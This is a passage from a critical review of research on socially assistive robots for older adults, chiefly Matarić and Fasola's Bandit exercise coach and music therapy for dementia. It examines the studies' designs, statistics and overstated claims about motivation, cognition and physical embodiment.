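By 2008 Matarić's group was also working with people who had dementia. The disease had no cure, but activities such as music therapy could help people live as well as possible with it. *Improving the quality of life of people with dementia* describes a plan for a robot to play a music game with the person and offer encouragement and company, in order to maintain or improve their attention. The researchers wanted the robot to adapt to each individual and to complement human helpers. Wade and colleagues list the game among the uses of Bandit.

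The early papers made modest claims. Tapus and Matarić (2008) called *Socially assistive robotic music therapist for maintaining attention of older adults* a preliminary study. *Music therapist robot for individuals with cognitive* (2009) presents a system that "will try" to provide customised help. Later that year, Tapus, Ţǎpuş and Matarić (2009) reported in *The use of socially assistive robots* that the approach could engage patients and keep them interested in the robot, which increased their "positive behavior".

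The group also ran an eight-month pilot that compared the robot with a simulated version. *The role of physical embodiment of a therapist robot* (2009) reports that people preferred the physical robot and that interaction with it was more efficient and natural. Eight months is far longer than the hour each person spent in the stroke pilot, so this study had a better chance of detecting a loss of interest. However, one of its stated aims was to show the benefits of a physical body, rather than to test whether it had any.

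Wade and colleagues summarise two other studies that make an advantage for the physical robot more plausible, though neither was about dementia. In one, from Matarić's own group, people solving a puzzle found a robot in the room more watchful and more enjoyable than the same robot shown on a monitor or a simulation. In the other, people on a weight-loss programme recorded their progress on paper, on a laptop or with a simple robot, and those with the robot kept going longest.

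The group's reported findings on the music game concern the interaction and people's behaviour during it. They do not establish that anyone's memory or attention improved outside the game. People can get better at a game by learning its rules or becoming familiar with the music. To show an effect on cognition, researchers would need separate tests before and after the programme, and a comparison group, because dementia usually gets worse over time. A patient whose scores stay level for eight months may have benefited, but only if similar patients without the robot declined.

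Later descriptions of this field have not always kept that distinction. In 2015, Andrist and colleagues, including Tapus, wrote that socially assistive robots had improved the cognitive abilities of people with dementia and other impairments. The engagement and "positive behavior" reported in 2009 would not justify that claim. Keeping someone with dementia interested and in good spirits is worthwhile in itself, but it is not the same as improving their cognitive abilities.

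### Dementia trials by other groups

Other groups have reported benefits for mood and behaviour. At one care facility, therapists used NAO, a small humanoid robot, in individual and group sessions over three months. Apathy and irritability decreased among those who attended. But the therapists operated the robot by remote control and used it to play recordings and carry small objects, so it was more a therapist's tool than an independent coach.

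In a randomised trial at a rest home, people with dementia became less agitated and less depressed after twelve weeks of twice-weekly sessions with Paro, a robot seal that does no coaching. A robot can apparently improve mood without giving instructions or adapting its coaching style.

A study of piano lessons is more similar to the music game. Eleven people with mild cognitive impairment, which is less severe than dementia, had one lesson a week from a robot for four weeks. The researchers reported improvements in several areas of cognition, but they had designed the study to find out whether such lessons were feasible. The study was too small and short to establish a lasting benefit.

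## Bandit as an exercise coach for older adults

After the music game, Matarić and Juan Fasola, a colleague in her laboratory, programmed Bandit to lead older people through seated arm exercises, or "chair aerobics", a task in which software could count what people did. *Using Socially Assistive Human–Robot Interaction to Motivate Physical Exercise for Older Adults* (Fasola and Mataric, 2012) presented the system. *Socially Assistive Robot Exercise Coach* (Fasola and Matarić, 2013) then reported two studies, one on the robot's manner and one on whether its physical body mattered. Fasola and Matarić recruited participants through be.group, an organisation of senior living communities in Southern California.

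### A session with the robot

The user sits in a chair facing Bandit, which moves its arms into a pose and asks the user to copy it. A single camera films the user, and software works out the position of the user's arms from colour or movement, so the user needs no sensors or markers. If the pose is wrong, Bandit explains how to correct it, for example by asking the user to bend the left forearm inward a little. Once the pose is right, Bandit praises the user and shows the next one. It occasionally reports the user's high score. The user replies by pressing buttons on a Wiimote, the wireless controller of a Nintendo games console.

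No human operator controls the robot. It can also coach in more detail than the Pioneer in the stroke pilot.

The system has four games:

- In the Workout game, Bandit shows one pose at a time and the user copies it. This is the fastest of the four.
- In the Sequence game, Bandit shows a pair of poses and the user repeats the pair three times, making six movements in all.
- In the Imitation game, the user chooses the movements and Bandit copies them.
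- In the Memory game, the user memorises an ever-longer sequence of poses and tries to beat their own high score.

### Challenge, choice and praise

The design draws on psychological research into intrinsic motivation. Fasola and Matarić wrote that intrinsic motivation is better than outside rewards at keeping people to a task over the long term. They cited a 1976 conference paper by Dienstbier and Leak on the effect of paying people to maintain weight loss, which is weak support for a claim about exercise in old age.

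The researchers drew mainly on the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's theory of flow, a state of absorption in which an activity is most enjoyable. According to the theory, people are intrinsically motivated when a task is challenging but manageable. They get bored if it is too easy and frustrated if it is too hard. They also need clear goals and immediate feedback. The researchers added choice, indirect competition and praise because earlier work had linked all three to intrinsic motivation.

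The games use these ingredients unevenly. The user controls the routine in the Imitation game, while Bandit chooses every pose in the Workout game. Only the Memory game is designed to adjust its difficulty to the user, with a sequence that gets longer as the user succeeds. Otherwise, the system relied on switching games regularly to keep people from getting bored or frustrated.

Later studies support some of this. *Social Buddy or Exercise Coach?*, by Hata, Hu and colleagues, summarises an experiment by Avioz-Sarig and co-workers in which people succeeded at 80 per cent of exercises with continuous feedback and 64 per cent with feedback only at the end of each one. The case for giving users a choice is less clear. In another study the paper summarises, people considered a robot that learned their preferences more competent and trustworthy than one they adjusted themselves.

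### A friendly coach and a plain one

The first study tested the robot's manner. Thirteen people aged 77 to 92, twelve of them women, exercised for ten minutes with each of two versions of Bandit. The friendly version praised correct poses, reassured people when they failed, joked, used their names and referred to past experiences with them. The plain version demonstrated, corrected and kept score, but did none of those things. Seven people started with the friendly version and six with the plain one.

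Eleven of the 13 participants rated the friendly version of the robot as more enjoyable, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.005). Ten rated it as more useful, but that difference was not significant. The friendly version also scored significantly higher as a companion and as an exercise coach. When asked to choose between the two versions, 11 people said the friendly one was better at motivating exercise, and 11 said they would choose it for future sessions. Ten found the plain version more boring. One participant said of the friendly robot, "It's nice to hear your name, it's personal."

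The participants clearly preferred the friendly coach to the plain one. The study can't show whether the praise, the names or the jokes made the difference, because the researchers changed them all together. The study also didn't test the rest of the theory, since both versions offered the same challenges and choices.

Fasola and Matarić went further and concluded that praise and friendly conversation increase intrinsic motivation. But they based this on what people said after two sessions, each fixed at ten minutes. A more direct test would have let people decide when to stop, as Tapus and colleagues had done in their personality experiment, and measured how long they kept exercising with each version.

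### The robot in the room and the robot on a screen

The earlier puzzle study by Matarić's group, which tested the effect of physical embodiment, used the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019) list two such experiments, a pilot with 11 adults in 2006 and a follow-up with 21 in 2007. They classify both as favouring the physical robot on task performance and on people's impressions. However, the robot was the armless Pioneer, and the participants were not specifically older people.

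The second exercise study was larger and longer, with 33 participants aged 68 to 88, 27 of them women. Everyone had five 20-minute sessions over two weeks. For the first four, 16 people exercised with Bandit and 17 with a computer simulation of Bandit on a flat screen. The groups swapped for the fifth session. Participants rated the coach after the fourth and fifth sessions, and the table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

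| Rating | Robot-first group: robot (session 4) | Robot-first group: screen (session 5) | Screen-first group: screen (session 4) | Screen-first group: robot (session 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyable | 7.51 | 6.94 | 6.00 | 7.11 |
| Useful | 8.14 | 7.70 | 6.19 | 7.51 |
| Helpful | 8.11 | 8.28 | 6.26 | 7.44 |
| Good companion | 7.48 | 7.12 | 6.23 | 7.42 |
| Good exercise partner | 7.18 | 6.95 | 5.76 | 7.01 |

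After four sessions, the group with the physical robot gave significantly higher ratings for enjoyment, usefulness and helpfulness. It also rated its robot higher as a companion and exercise partner, but those differences could more easily be due to chance.

The robot's advantage looks smaller once the groups swapped versions. People who moved from the screen to the robot raised their enjoyment rating by 1.11 points, but those who moved the other way lowered theirs by only 0.57 and rated the screen version slightly higher for helpfulness. Averaging the two changes gives the physical robot an advantage of about 0.8 points in enjoyment, little more than half the 1.5-point gap between the groups after session four. Fasola and Matarić suggested that experience with the physical robot may have carried over into people's ratings of the screen version. People in the robot-first group may also have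 been more generous raters.

The results were much clearer when participants chose directly between the two at the end. Of the 33, 27 said they would prefer to exercise with the physical robot, four preferred the simulation, and two saw no difference. Twenty-two thought the physical robot was better at motivating them, and four thought the simulation was. They were less divided about its intelligence, as one would expect, since the same coaching system ran both. The researchers repeated the study with 33 young adults, mostly men, and got similar results.

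They also combined the older participants' answers to eight questions into 201 votes for the physical robot and 63 for the simulation, apparently by splitting ties equally. They calculated a p-value below 0.0001 by treating these votes as independent, although each person supplied eight of them. The preference is strong enough on the individual questions that the combined test isn't needed.

### Better ratings without more exercise

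The researchers recorded 15 measures of what people did in the sessions, including completed exercises, pauses and corrections. On average, people completed about 108 exercises in a session with the physical robot, or one every 11 seconds, and took one break. In the Workout game, Bandit corrected only 7.4 per cent of poses, and nobody failed a pose or needed a reminder to move.

Participants complied well during sessions, and their compliance is much better documented than in the stroke pilot. But the figures cover only sessions with the physical robot, so on their own they can't show whether its body made people exercise more. Deng and colleagues provide the missing comparison in their review of 65 experiments, where they classify the 33-person study as one in which people had better impressions of the physical robot but task performance was equal. Matarić co-authored both the study and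 the review, so this is not a hostile reading of the data.

The study had 16 people in one group and 17 in the other, so it could have missed a modest difference. But it provides no evidence that the robot's body led to more exercise.

Deng and colleagues suggest that people saw Bandit as a peer, so it neither inspired the confidence that an authority figure would nor made them feel that they had to support it. But elsewhere in the review they score its social role as 8 on a scale from 1 (subordinate) to 9 (superior), which is much closer to a superior than to a peer.

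A simpler explanation is that the exercises were too easy to reveal a difference. If nobody fails a pose or has to be told to move, a better coach can't improve the results much. Fasola and Matarić interpreted the absence of failures as a sign of motivation, but according to the theory of flow, tasks should stretch people. The Workout game may have been a pleasant way to keep moving without much of the challenge that was supposed to make it motivating.

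Other experiments are more favourable to physical robots. About 70 per cent of those in the review that measured task performance found an advantage for the physical version. One was the group's dementia pilot with a simulated robot, for which the review lists only three participants. A 2022 study by Salomons and co-workers compared a robot in people's homes with a video of it on a tablet. According to Hata and colleagues, people performed 69 per cent of exercises correctly with the robot and 57 per cent with the tablet. A physical robot may therefore help people do exercises correctly, even if it doesn't increase how much they exercise.

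Hata and colleagues cite Fasola and Mataric (2013), *A socially assistive robot exercise coach for the elderly*, for the finding that people strongly preferred a physical robot. They then describe the result from Salomons, that people did more exercises correctly, as validating that preference. But performance is a different outcome from preference, and arguably a more useful one.

### Novelty and the missing comparisons

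Fasola and Matarić compared the two groups after the fourth session because they thought novelty was less likely to influence ratings by then. This was an improvement on the hour-long stroke pilot.

But the researchers did not collect ratings after the first session, so they couldn't tell whether enjoyment had risen or fallen by the fourth. The swap also reintroduced novelty. Their overall evaluation of the system combines the robot-first group's fourth session with the screen-first group's fifth, so 17 of the 33 people were exercising with the physical robot for the first time. The average of 108 exercises comes from the same sessions. Everyone also chose between the robot and the screen version just after switching from one to the other.

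For the overall evaluation, the researchers tested whether people's ratings were higher than a "neutral" set, which they generated themselves by spreading scores evenly from 1 to 10, for an average of 5.5. People's ratings averaged 7.3 for enjoyment and 7.8 for usefulness, both significantly higher than the neutral set.

The wide spread of the invented scores made the test stricter than a simple comparison with 5.5, the midpoint of the scale, so the scores did not exaggerate the statistical result. But scoring above the midpoint does not show that Bandit was a good coach. People who volunteer for a robot study may well be polite about the robot, and even the simulation averaged 6.0 for enjoyment. The researchers also needed ratings of another way of exercising, such as a class with a human instructor or an exercise video.

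The exercise counts have the same limitation. No group exercised without a coach, so the study cannot show how many of the 108 exercises people would have done anyway. The researchers also did not count exercise outside the sessions. People were willing to work with the robot at five appointments in two weeks, but it is unclear whether they would keep up a programme.

The researchers inferred motivation mostly from enjoyment, because enjoyment characterises intrinsic motivation. But in *Examining Engagement and Motivation in a Conversational Robotic Exercise Coach*, a study with ten people aged 59 and over, participants with low motivation still rated their exercise sessions highly. A robot may make exercise pleasant for people who would otherwise not do it, but a high rating doesn't show that they will keep exercising.

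*Motivating Older Adults to Exercise at Home* describes a study by researchers elsewhere in which seven older people trained in their own homes for 12 to 14 weeks, using a robot, a video and written instructions in turn. This design is better suited to testing adherence because it compares the robot with cheap alternatives in the setting where people would use it, but seven participants are too few for a firm answer.

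### Do older adults come back?

*Brain-Robot Interface for Exercise Mimicry* (2025) reports a "modest number" of works on robot exercise instructors over the past two decades.

Hata and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied whether a robot's personality would motivate older adults to return. They invited three women aged 61 to 80 to exercise with a Pepper robot once a week for up to four weeks. The women could withdraw at any time and received 20 dollars per session to cover parking. In each session, they did bicep curls and lateral raises with two versions of the robot. The "social buddy" chatted with them using the language model GPT-4o and did the exercises alongside them. The "exercise coach" gave feedback on their movements but did not chat or exercise.

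Most of the women had no clear preference in the first week, but by the second the majority favoured the coach. One found it distracting to talk while exercising. Another preferred chat when she had energy and stricter direction when she was tired. Their ratings of the robot also improved as they learned how to talk to it, so first impressions can be too low as well as too high. The preliminary results do not include attendance, so they don't show whether users would return.

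This result and the older people's preference for a friendly Bandit both fit the idea that older people want a competent coach first and like it better if it is also pleasant. Both versions of Bandit demonstrated exercises and corrected mistakes, and the friendly one added encouragement, whereas the social buddy offered conversation in place of correction. The women in the Carnegie Mellon pilot asked for a mixture of competence and friendliness, with the coach demonstrating the exercises as well as correcting them.

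Hata and colleagues also cite a two-and-a-half-year clinical evaluation of personalised robots in cardiac rehabilitation, in which 97 per cent of participants recommended the system. Approval was high and the evaluation unusually long, but a recommendation still measures only how much people liked the system. Responses were more mixed in *Experiences of a Humanoid Robot-Led Physical Training Program for Home-Living Older Persons*, which interviewed eleven older people living at home. They found the robot-led programme easy to follow and thought it might improve their mental well-being, but it needed exercises better suited to the individual and a more suitable robot.

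One of the few figures for adherence comes from a programme that used a robot only as a video link. *Usability of Videoconferencing for Physical Exercise Interventions in Older Adults* (2025) summarises a pilot by Robin and co-workers, in which an occupational therapist led exercises through a mobile telepresence robot. The 21 participants, aged 83.5 on average, had two one-hour sessions a week for four to six weeks. Seventeen stayed in the study, but the adherence rate was only 58 per cent, even with a therapist leading the sessions. Internet problems interrupted or shortened some sessions, and participants rated the system's usability as low.

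The strongest result on everyday exercise comes from Carmen, a virtual coach whose algorithm Timothy Bickmore created. Northeastern University's *The new fitness coach might not have a body* reports that participants who used Carmen increased their walking by an average of 154 minutes a week, compared with 132 minutes for those with human coaches. Carmen's users also had significant reductions in blood pressure and body-mass index. The friendly Bandit's manner was based partly on Bickmore's earlier research on long-term relationships between people and computers. The Carmen study did not compare the virtual coach with a robot, but it suggests that a virtual coach can increase exercise between sessions, which the Bandit studies did not measure.

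Hong Kong Polytechnic University has registered a randomised pilot trial, *Increasing Physical Activity with a Social Robot-assisted Exercise Intervention in Older Adults*, which may provide firmer evidence about robots. The university plans to enrol 40 older people with hearing loss.
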